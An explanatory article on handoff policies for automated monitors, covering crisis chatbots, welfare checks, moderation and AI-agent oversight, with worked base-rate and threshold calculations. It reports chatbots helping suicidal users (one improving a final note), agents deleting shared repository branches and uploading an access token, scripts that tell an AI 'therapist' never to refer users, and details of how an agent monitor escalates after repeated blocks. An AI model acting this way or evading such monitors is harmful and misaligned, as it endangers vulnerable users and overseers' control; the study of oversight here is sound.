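# When an automated monitoring system should hand a case to a human responder

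## What a handoff decision involves

Companies and public services use software to monitor far more conversations, posts, households and computer programs than their staff could follow. When the software detects a sign of danger, it can act by itself, do nothing, or pass the case to a person. The last option is a handoff, which many sources call escalation. A handoff policy specifies which cases go to a person, who that person is, and how soon they must receive the case.

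A handoff policy is hard to design because few of the cases the software monitors involve danger, so most alarms are false. It is also hard because an alarm protects no one until someone acts on it.

### The path of a case

Talking Buddy is a chatbot that phones tens of thousands of older South Koreans who live alone to check on them. In late 2024 it called Chung Yun-hee, a woman in her seventies, while she was vomiting in her apartment near Seoul. She managed a few words and hung up. The service alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia.

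Her story, from The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), includes every stage of a handoff. The detector is the software that scores each call for danger. When the score passes a set level, called the threshold, the case becomes an alert. A reviewer inside the organisation then judges whether the alert is real, and a responder, someone with the means to help, acts on it. At Talking Buddy, the social worker reviews the alert and begins the response, reading the transcript, listening to the recording, phoning the person and, if necessary, bringing in local officials.

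*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for effective human oversight of an AI system. The relevant information must reach the people overseeing it, they must notice it and interpret it correctly, and they need both the authority to intervene and a workable way to do so. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

Some dangers never produce a signal. *Inability to get up after falling*, a study of people over 90, recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up. In 141 of these, the person had a call alarm, usually a pendant or a bell in the room, but did not use it in 113 of them. When a signal does arrive, the detector may score it wrongly, as Talking Buddy can when a television is loud. Software can also recognise danger and still not pass it on. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health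 Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Human reviewers also miss cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used an AI coding program that asked their permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one, and only 143 testers refused it. The testers were not trained reviewers, and they may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also reports that people looking for something uncommon answer "no" more often and so miss more of the real cases.

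At the last stage, the responder may be missing or late. ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact for the service to notify in a crisis, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set the feature up. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, an analysis of 26 filmed falls by three frail older people, staff took eight minutes on average to answer a call alarm, and once as long as 33.

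These losses compound. If four successive stages each pass on 90% of the real cases that reach them, only 66% get to the end. A supplier's figure for how many dangers its detector catches is therefore an upper limit on how many people the whole system can help.

### Four settings

Most chatbots that people confide in during a crisis are general-purpose assistants. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she had kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains how ChatGPT now hands over such cases. When automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact, and a small trained team reviews the situation before any message is sent. SecurityBrief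 Asia reported that OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company will notify the police when reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to other people.

For welfare-check systems that monitor people who live alone, the sign of danger is often silence. The Seo-gu district of Gwangju, in South Korea, monitors the phone records of 1,680 people at high risk of dying alone. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Seo-gu, Gwangju Prevents Lonely Deaths Using Call Records and Step Counts*, a period without calls triggers an automated call, then a second one, and a member of staff takes over if nobody answers. *‘Are You Dead?’* (Ng, 2026) describes a simpler Chinese app whose users tap a button once a day. After two missed days, the app emails their emergency contact. Two days is too long for some emergencies. *Concept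 of the term long lie* reports that older people who fall wait nine to twenty minutes for help on average, that some wait more than an hour, and that lying on the floor can cause dehydration, infection and loss of consciousness.

In content moderation, the detector scores posts, images and videos against the platform's rules. The software can remove or hide a post without human approval, so moderators mainly see the cases it cannot settle. A moderator who judges a post can usually also take it down, so the reviewer and the responder are the same person unless a threat requires the police.

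AI agent oversight concerns programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, for instance by editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent tries another approach, and a person is told only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Other monitors check the record afterwards. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts to its safety and security teams, many of them from deliberate tests.

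| Setting | What counts as a case | Who responds | Time available | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis chatbots | A conversation that points to suicide, self-harm or violence | Trusted contact, parent, counsellor or police | Minutes to hours | Lost privacy and a frightened relative; at worst, police at the door | A death or serious injury |
| Welfare-check systems | A worrying answer, a fall or an unexplained silence | Social worker, relative or ambulance crew | Minutes after a fall or in acute illness; longer for some missed check-ins | A phone call or a wasted visit | Hours on the floor, untreated illness or a death alone |
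| Content moderation | A post that breaks the rules or threatens someone | Moderator; police for a credible threat | Minutes while a post is spreading; otherwise hours or days | A moderator's time, or the removal of a legitimate post | Harm to the post's targets and viewers |
| AI agent oversight | An action that is destructive, unauthorised or planted by an attacker | The user or a security engineer | Seconds before an action runs; hours or days in a later audit | One retry by the agent, or an interruption | Deleted data, leaked secrets or a broken service |

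The mistakes in the table differ greatly in how much harm they do. One makes a coding agent retry a command, which takes a moment, while another sends the police to someone who made a dark joke, and that person may never confide in anything again. These two mistakes call for different thresholds, even if the detectors are equally good.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and in 500 of them somebody is in imminent danger. The base rate, meaning the share of monitored conversations that are real cases, is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The detector flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and 1% of the other conversations (its false-alarm rate).

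| | Imminent danger | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Each of the 9,995 flagged but harmless conversations is a false alarm. A miss is a real danger that no responder reaches in time. Misses include the 50 unflagged cases and any of the 450 flagged ones that a reviewer dismisses or a responder reaches too late. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 450 out of 10,445, or 4.3%. Reviewers will therefore open about 22 harmless conversations for every one that involves real danger.

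The false-alarm rate and the precision are easy to confuse. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that one harmless conversation in a hundred sets off the detector. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 4%, so 96 alerts in a hundred are wrong.

The invented base rate is plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That category is much wider than imminent danger, so the rate on a real service may well be lower than in the example.

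### Why rarity is enough

Nothing is wrong with the invented detector. It is 90 times as likely to flag a dangerous conversation as a harmless one. But there are 1,999 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and a small fraction of a very large number is still large. With π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

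If s stays at 90% and f at 1%, precision depends on how common danger is. It would be 98.9% if half of all conversations were dangerous, 90.9% if 10% were, and 47.6% if 1% were. In the example, where 0.05% are dangerous, it is 4.3%. Catching all 500 dangerous cases would raise that only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise it to 31%.

Suicide researchers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. *Suicide risk assessment* discusses a study that followed more than 80,000 people over four years. Participants who thought about death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who never had such thoughts. This is a strong warning sign, but the rates were 10 in 3,000 and 1 in 3,000, so 2,990 of every 3,000 people with the warning sign did not die by suicide.

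*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of prediction models and calculates how one hypothetical model would perform for different populations and outcomes. The model flags real cases at ten times the rate it flags others. With that ratio held constant, its precision would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group.

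The same effect makes detectors look better in tests, because researchers often build test sets in which real cases are plentiful. In one of the reviewed studies, by Edgcomb, nearly half of the 600 children had harmed themselves, and 90% of the model's alerts were correct. At the 0.4% base rate that Bentley's study recorded among 812,114 patients, the same error rates would mean that about 4% of alerts were correct. Evaluations of detectors for AI agents have the same weakness. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they recalculated results on the assumption that 2% of sessions are attacked, one of their own detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

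Their results also show that a detector's false-alarm rate depends on the sessions it monitors. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", the harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. Welfare services encounter hard negatives too. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, the supervisor of Talking Buddy in Gyeonggi province said that older people who say they are weak enough to die are often using a figure of speech, and that staff who follow up frequently find them cheerful. A detector tested only on calm conversation will raise more false alarms than its makers expect.

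### What "accuracy" hides

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The hypothetical detector classifies 450 dangerous and 989,505 harmless conversations correctly, which makes it 99.0% accurate. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about all 999,500 harmless conversations and score 99.95%, though it would help nobody. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that accuracy measures little except how the detector handles the harmless ones.

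This problem also occurs in practice. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites a review of suicide prediction models from five countries in which most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or lower. The AUROC, which researchers often report, can mislead in a similar way. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the base rate. The detector with 12.2 false alerts per true one had an AUROC of 0.879, which most readers would consider good. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stating the sensitivity at a chosen false-alarm rate and keeping the full table of right and wrong decisions. Anyone setting a handoff policy also needs the base rate to work out how many alerts will be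 real.

Researchers disagree about whether 4.3% is too low. Spittal and colleagues conclude that suicide prediction models are too inaccurate either to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* replies that low precision is unavoidable for rare outcomes and can still be worth acting on. It cites an economic analysis of American primary care in which safety planning and a phone call were cost-effective even if only 0.8% of the flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide. Much of the dispute depends on what follows an alert. If the invented chatbot sent police after every alert, they would make 9,995 needless visits a day, whereas showing a crisis line's number in the same conversations would cost almost nothing.

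## Choosing who should receive the case

What happens after an alert depends mostly on who receives it. A crisis chatbot can pass a case to five kinds of recipient, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who sees a helpline number | Decide whether to call | A moment's irritation |
| A live counsellor | Talk, judge the danger, agree on a plan | An unwanted conversation |
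| An internal reviewer | Read the conversation, then dismiss the alert or pass it on | A stranger has read something private |
| A chosen contact or a parent | Phone, visit, stay with the user | A secret is out, and a relationship may change |
| Emergency services or police | Find the user, force a door, take them to hospital | Officers at the door, perhaps a forced hospital stay |

Each recipient needs a separate threshold because a false alarm generally does more harm the further down the table the recipient is. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need does so little harm that the invented chatbot could lower its threshold for doing so, to reach some of the 50 people its detector misses. But if it messaged a friend or parent after every alert, 9,995 of its 10,445 daily messages would frighten someone needlessly. Before telling a relative, the company needs either a much higher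 score or a reviewer who removes most of the false alarms.

The decision to send a case to the police should depend on how imminent the danger is and whether a less forceful response would work, not only on a high detector score. Even if a detector puts the probability that a user is in danger at 95%, a counsellor is still a better choice than the police if the user is willing to talk to one.

Who should receive the case first can depend on the circumstances. If a teenager's distress comes from home, a message to a parent may do more damage than a call from a stranger. A counsellor the user has chosen to ring is also very different from one who appears in the chat uninvited. China's draft rules for AI companions required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing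 in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

### How crisis lines choose

Telephone crisis lines have made this choice for decades. The largest in the United States, the 988 Lifeline, is a network of more than 200 independently run centres. Its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation and to carry out a safety assessment if the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. When the danger is imminent, the counsellor first tries to involve the caller in protecting themselves, using the least invasive step that will keep them safe. As a last resort, the counsellor must send emergency services against the caller's wishes, but only if the caller cannot or will not act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way.

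Under the policy, counsellors can also consult a supervisor about a dispatch at any hour. The centre must check that the emergency services reached the person, and a supervisor reviews each case afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examines how counsellors applied an earlier version of these rules. Between February and September 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in questionnaires on 491 calls in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. In 76.4% of these calls, the caller agreed to at least one protective step, such as making a safety plan, accepting a follow-up call or getting rid of the means of suicide. In 39.1%, the counsellor judged that the risk had fallen enough by the end of the call to make emergency services unnecessary. Counsellors sent emergency services with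 the caller's agreement in 19.1% of calls and without it in 24.6%.

Counsellors intervened without consent on 18% of calls where the caller was highly engaged with them and on 54% of calls where engagement was low. The link held after adjusting for attempts in progress. Emergency services went out on 76.8% of the 99 calls with an attempt in progress, compared with 37.9% in an earlier study, from before the Lifeline had a policy on imminent risk.

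The odds of intervening without the caller's consent were 2.3 times as high for volunteers as for paid counsellors. Volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week on the phones and paid staff 28.5. The researchers suspect that practice explains the difference, though they could not separate its effect from that of being paid. A company that staffs its review team with occasional part-timers might find that they, too, are more likely to call the police.

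The study cannot show whether the counsellors chose well, because every figure comes from a counsellor's own account and the researchers could not follow up with callers to learn who had been in danger or who survived. The percentages still give a rough idea of scale. If counsellors could reach all 450 of the real cases that the hypothetical chatbot flags, and the calls went as they did in 2012, about 176 a day would end without needing emergency services and about 111 would end with a dispatch that the user had not agreed to. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Gould's callers had chosen to phone a crisis line.

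*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) gives newer and larger figures. Over four financial years, from 2020 to 2023, the main group of reporting centres sent emergency services in response to 2.0% of nearly two million calls. Among the 66,209 calls that involved imminent risk, 25.3% led to a dispatch with the caller's consent and 24.8% to a dispatch without it. In another 8.4%, emergency services went out but could not find the person. The 988 Lifeline tells the public that over half of its emergency dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's figures for these centres, the share is over half if the cases where the person was not found are excluded, and 43% if they are included.

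Centres also differ widely in how often they send emergency services. In 2007 data from four centres, one did so on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect different callers, but the Lifeline took it to mean that the centres differed substantially in how they defined or responded to imminent risk.

### The harm a police visit can do

The Lifeline acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws mainly on the experiences of people who have sought help, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. When the Lifeline revised its policy in 2022, it dropped the term "active rescue", which had meant sending help to someone who had not agreed to it. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was "not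 that different" in practice.

Fear of such a visit can stop people from speaking at all. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, report that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid being hospitalized against their will. They also heard that forced intervention is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

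All this is stronger evidence that people fear police visits than that the visits injure people. The poll measured worry, not whether people stayed silent because of it, and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to contribute to a report about bad experiences. A company deciding whether to send police would want to know how often these visits end in injury or death, and how many people stay silent because they fear one. The poll and the Lifeline's dispatch counts don't provide either figure.

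Even a modest effect would matter, though, because the detector can't flag people who keep their thoughts to themselves. Suppose that fear of the police led one in ten of the 500 people in danger on the invented chatbot to do this. At 90% sensitivity, the detector would flag 405 of the remaining 450, which is 45 fewer than if all 500 had shared their thoughts. Sending police would have to do enough good among those 405 to make up for the 45 people no longer flagged.

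Chatbot companies have mostly not referred self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not doing so, to respect users' privacy, and it reserves police referrals for threats to other people. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases either to the police or directly to a human supporter.

### How ChatGPT alerts a friend or a parent

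In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which adds a recipient between the helpline and the police. An adult user can nominate one other adult in advance through ChatGPT's settings. The nominee receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept, and the feature is inactive until they do. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation. The Lifeline's policy follows the same logic, since a user who chooses to phone a friend loses no privacy. The weakness is that users who want no interference learn from the warning to stop typing.

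If a reviewer then agrees that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance on how to do so. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

OpenAI's one-hour target is quick for a human review but slow for some crises. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a study of counsellor training, reports that people can move from suicidal thoughts to an attempt within days, hours or even minutes. The message is also brief, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the friend who reads it unable to tell whether to send a kind text or drive over immediately.

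Some friends who are alerted will contact emergency services themselves. In *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues collected reports on 172 calls to crisis centres from people worried about someone at imminent risk, mostly a relative or friend. According to Drapeau's summary of the study, 58.1% of the calls led to someone contacting emergency services, with the caller doing so in about a third of cases and the counsellor in about a quarter. These callers were already alarmed enough to ring a crisis line, so the share among people who receive a message from ChatGPT is probably lower. Still, alerting a friend makes a police visit more likely, and a company should take that into account when setting its threshold for alerting friends.

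The other limit is coverage. If one in ten users had nominated a contact, and people in danger were as likely to have done so as everyone else, only 45 of the hypothetical chatbot's 450 flagged cases could go to a friend.

For teenagers, the recipient is a parent. Since late 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their child's. They cannot read the child's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text and push notification if its software and its reviewers both find possible signs of acute distress. As with Trusted Contact, the notice contains only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. It goes to whichever parent linked the account, whereas an adult using Trusted Contact chooses someone they would want to hear from.

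### The dispute over early referral

Showing the user a helpline number is the mildest form of handoff. Most large chatbot companies now provide crisis resources, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should keep talking to the user. Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini was meant to redirect the user to crisis resources and end the conversation when a message looked very likely to concern self-harm. ChatGPT was meant to respond with empathy and offer calming exercises while pointing the user to professional help.

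The argument for early referral is based on cases where chatbots kept talking to suicidal users. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside argues that chatbots are built to be agreeable and can collaborate in plans for suicide. Suicidal users share scripts online that set up an AI "therapist" and tell it never to refer them to anyone. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry and asked it to improve her final note to her family. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as "bridges" to other people and become more directive as distress rises. She also wants the companies to help pay for crisis lines so that counsellors are available to take direct handoffs.

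A technical argument supports the same view. Saltz and Leibowicz note that OpenAI found its safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on. So a chatbot is most likely to say something dangerous during a long exchange with a desperate person.

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that companies use templated referrals mainly to avoid liability and that this harms users. Someone who has had a bad experience with a hotline gains nothing from seeing its number again. A teenager admitting to distress for the first time may feel dismissed and not try again. The paper proposes that chatbots copy "community helpers", the teachers, clergy and peers who learn to spot a crisis, ask about it directly, calm the person and help them find support they would use. Such a chatbot might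 help write a safety plan, or let the user rehearse a call to a crisis line.

Their evidence is suggestive at best. They cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, most of whom wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and worried less about harm. But people who turned to a chatbot in a crisis and later answered a survey are not a representative sample, and the survey necessarily leaves out those who died. Several members of the team worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. They disclose these ties, which don't make the argument wrong, but a proposal to shield well-designed chatbots from liability would benefit Microsoft.

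How useful a referral is also depends on how much the helpline helps. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. But the study of counsellor training describes the effects as generally small and cites research in which suicidal urgency fell for only 16% of users, stayed the same for 76% and appeared to worsen for 8%. Few of these studies had a proper control group. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 654 callers for *National suicide prevention lifeline* and found that about half of those the Lifeline had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Those callers had spoken to a person first, so a referral that only shows a number on a screen may well be less effective. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents in which a "warm handoff",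 where the first helper connects the person directly to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Whiteside wants the chatbot to do more than give a phone number. In her model reply to someone in acute crisis, it offers to connect them to 988 and to share ways of lowering their stress while they are on the line. Kaveladze and colleagues want the chatbot to say that human support is more reliable and to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a user refuses every referral. Ending the conversation leaves that person alone, but continuing it leaves them with software that may fail. Neither side cites a trial comparing the two options.

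Without such a trial, it makes sense to set separate thresholds for showing a number and for ending the conversation. Showing the number early does very little harm, so a low score should be enough. Ending the conversation does far more harm, partly because the detector's only input is what the user types. Once the user leaves, the company can't tell whether the danger is growing or hand the case to someone else.

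### What the law requires

American states have begun to require crisis protocols, but so far the statutes concentrate on the mildest handoff, which is referring the user to a crisis service. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A company may not offer one unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, and it must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

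New York's shorter law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York Legislature, 2025), makes it illegal to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It too requires a referral notice. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (2025).

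Both statutes leave almost every decision in a handoff policy to the company. They set no threshold or minimum sensitivity, and they don't require a human to review a case, anyone to notify a friend or parent, or anyone to respond within a given time. A chatbot that showed a hotline number and then ended the conversation would satisfy the referral requirement in both states.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many referral notices they issued, describe their protocols, and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The count of notices will be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the detector is oversensitive, and the count will exclude people the detector missed. The enacted law does not require regular independent audits, although an earlier version of the bill did, according to an analysis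 for the California Legislature.

Twelve states have companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the rest take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis protocol to users who threaten other people. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers eating disorders. It lets companies use "automated or human-mediated responses" to refer users to help, so they may involve a human but don't have to (Washington Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026).

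California has since gone further for children with a statute, signed in September 2026, that requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that China's final measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026.

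These laws help only the users of products they cover. California's excludes bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. People in crisis mostly confide in general-purpose assistants, so a law that excluded those assistants would miss most of the conversations where a handoff matters.

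## Setting the threshold

These laws leave the threshold to the company, which has to set it by weighing how much a handoff helps someone in danger against how much it harms someone who isn't.

### A rule from benefits and costs

Let p be the probability that a case is real, B the benefit of reaching a real case, and C the cost of a false alarm. Out of many cases with the same p, a share p brings the benefit B, and the rest, 1 − p, incur the cost C. Handing them over does more good than harm if

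pB > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so a company can use the rule without putting a price on a life. The company still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to reach one more person.

B is smaller than the full harm of a missed case, because help sometimes fails. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an ovarian cancer example that measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. The harm is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated one and 5 for needless surgery. The benefit of operating on a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(80 + 5), or about 6%.

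For the invented chatbot, suppose getting a counsellor to one person in danger is worth 200 unwanted conversations with people who are fine. The threshold for involving a counsellor is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. If sending the police to one person in danger is worth only five needless visits, the police threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. A user with a 3% chance of being in danger should hear from a counsellor but not from the police. Both ratios are guesses, but the gap between them reflects how much more harm a needless police visit does than an unwanted conversation.

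The benefit of sending the police is only what they add to the next best option. For example, sending a counsellor might bring a benefit of 200 in a real case and a harm of 1 in a false alarm, from an unwanted conversation. A police visit might bring a benefit of 400 in a real case and a harm of 41 in a false alarm. Compared with doing nothing, the threshold for sending the police would be 41/441, or 9%. Compared with sending a counsellor, the police add a benefit of 200 and a harm of 40, which raises the threshold to 40/240, or 17%. If the police would add no benefit, no score is high enough to justify sending them.

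Health economists have also found that the right threshold depends on the response. An American primary care analysis cited in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* found that cognitive behavioural therapy was cost-effective only if at least 1.7% of flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide, about twice the threshold for safety planning and a phone call. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises the use of a single 3% threshold for cancer referrals because the costs of investigation and the harm of delay differ between cancers.

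For AI agents, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives an equivalent rule from the cost of a person's time and the cost of an agent's mistake. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 98% likely to be right.

### The marginal case and the average alert

The threshold applies to the marginal case, which is the one least likely to be real among those the company hands over. Precision is an average over all alerts, including those that are almost certainly real, so it is normally well above the threshold. At the 6% threshold in the ovarian cancer example, 64% of the flagged patients had cancer. A hospital that looked only at the 64% might think it was too reluctant to operate, when it was already operating on patients with a 6% risk of cancer.

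A company that judges its threshold by precision can make a similar mistake. Suppose the company in the invented chatbot example switches its detector to a stricter setting that catches 70% of real cases and flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.

| Per day | Original setting | Stricter setting | Flagged only by the original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 450 | 350 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | about 1,000 | about 9,000 |
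| Precision | 4.3% | 26% | 1.1% |
| Real cases not flagged | 50 | 150 | – |

The stricter setting raises precision sixfold, but it misses 100 more people a day. Of the conversations that only the original setting flags, 1.1% are real, which is above the 0.5% threshold for a counsellor and far below the 17% threshold for the police. The company should therefore keep the original setting for counsellors and use the stricter one, or one stricter still, for the police. The stricter setting avoids about 90 false alarms for each additional miss, so it is the better choice only if reaching one real case is worth less than avoiding 90 false alarms.

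Suicide prediction models involve the same trade-off. Spittal and colleagues describe a study of patients at mental health clinics in which the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic that acted only on those visits would miss more than half of the attempts and more than half of the suicides.

A shortage of reviewers can raise the threshold above the level the rule gives, especially if reviewers become less reliable as they receive more alerts, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes.

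### When a score is not a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a detector produces a score. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the danger is real, so that about one in ten cases scored at 10% are real. A detector can rank cases well without being calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed.

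Calibration errors do the most harm near the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out. If the threshold for sending police is 17%, scoring a 10% risk as 20% sends officers to someone's home, whereas scoring a 60% risk as 80% doesn't change the decision. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports that suicide researchers have nonetheless almost entirely overlooked calibration.

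Language models that act as detectors tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six older open-weight models on seven sets of harmful and harmless text and found all six overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant chosen to fit a set of labelled examples, and converts the result back. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, needed a constant of 9, which turns a stated 99% into about 62%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't fix a detector that ranks them badly.

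A detector calibrated for one population can be badly wrong for another. About half of Hu's test items were harmful. Suppose a detector calibrated on such a mixture gives a conversation a 90% chance of being dangerous, or odds of nine to one. On the invented chatbot, harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 1,999 to one, so the odds fall to 9 to 1,999 and the probability to about 0.45%, which is too low to justify even involving a counsellor. The company can easily correct the score if only the base rate has changed. If people also express danger differently, as a new group of teenage users might, the company needs new labelled cases.

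A threshold set in one language can also be unreliable in another. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models in 14 languages. The models choose between fixed options and give a probability for each, so a program can accept confident answers and pass the others to a person. The researchers set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were correct. In Tamil, the same threshold gave only 90% correct, doubling the error rate among accepted answers. On average, accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. On safety tasks in Swahili, the models were overconfident by 11.6 points more than in English.

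Du and colleagues restored accuracy to about 95% by using 500 labelled examples to set a new threshold for each language. But only 60% of the models' answers in Tamil then met the threshold, compared with 85% in English. A service that did this would have to send many more Tamil cases to people who read Tamil. The models also did better on test items translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items, so a company that tests its detector on machine translations will probably underestimate the problem.

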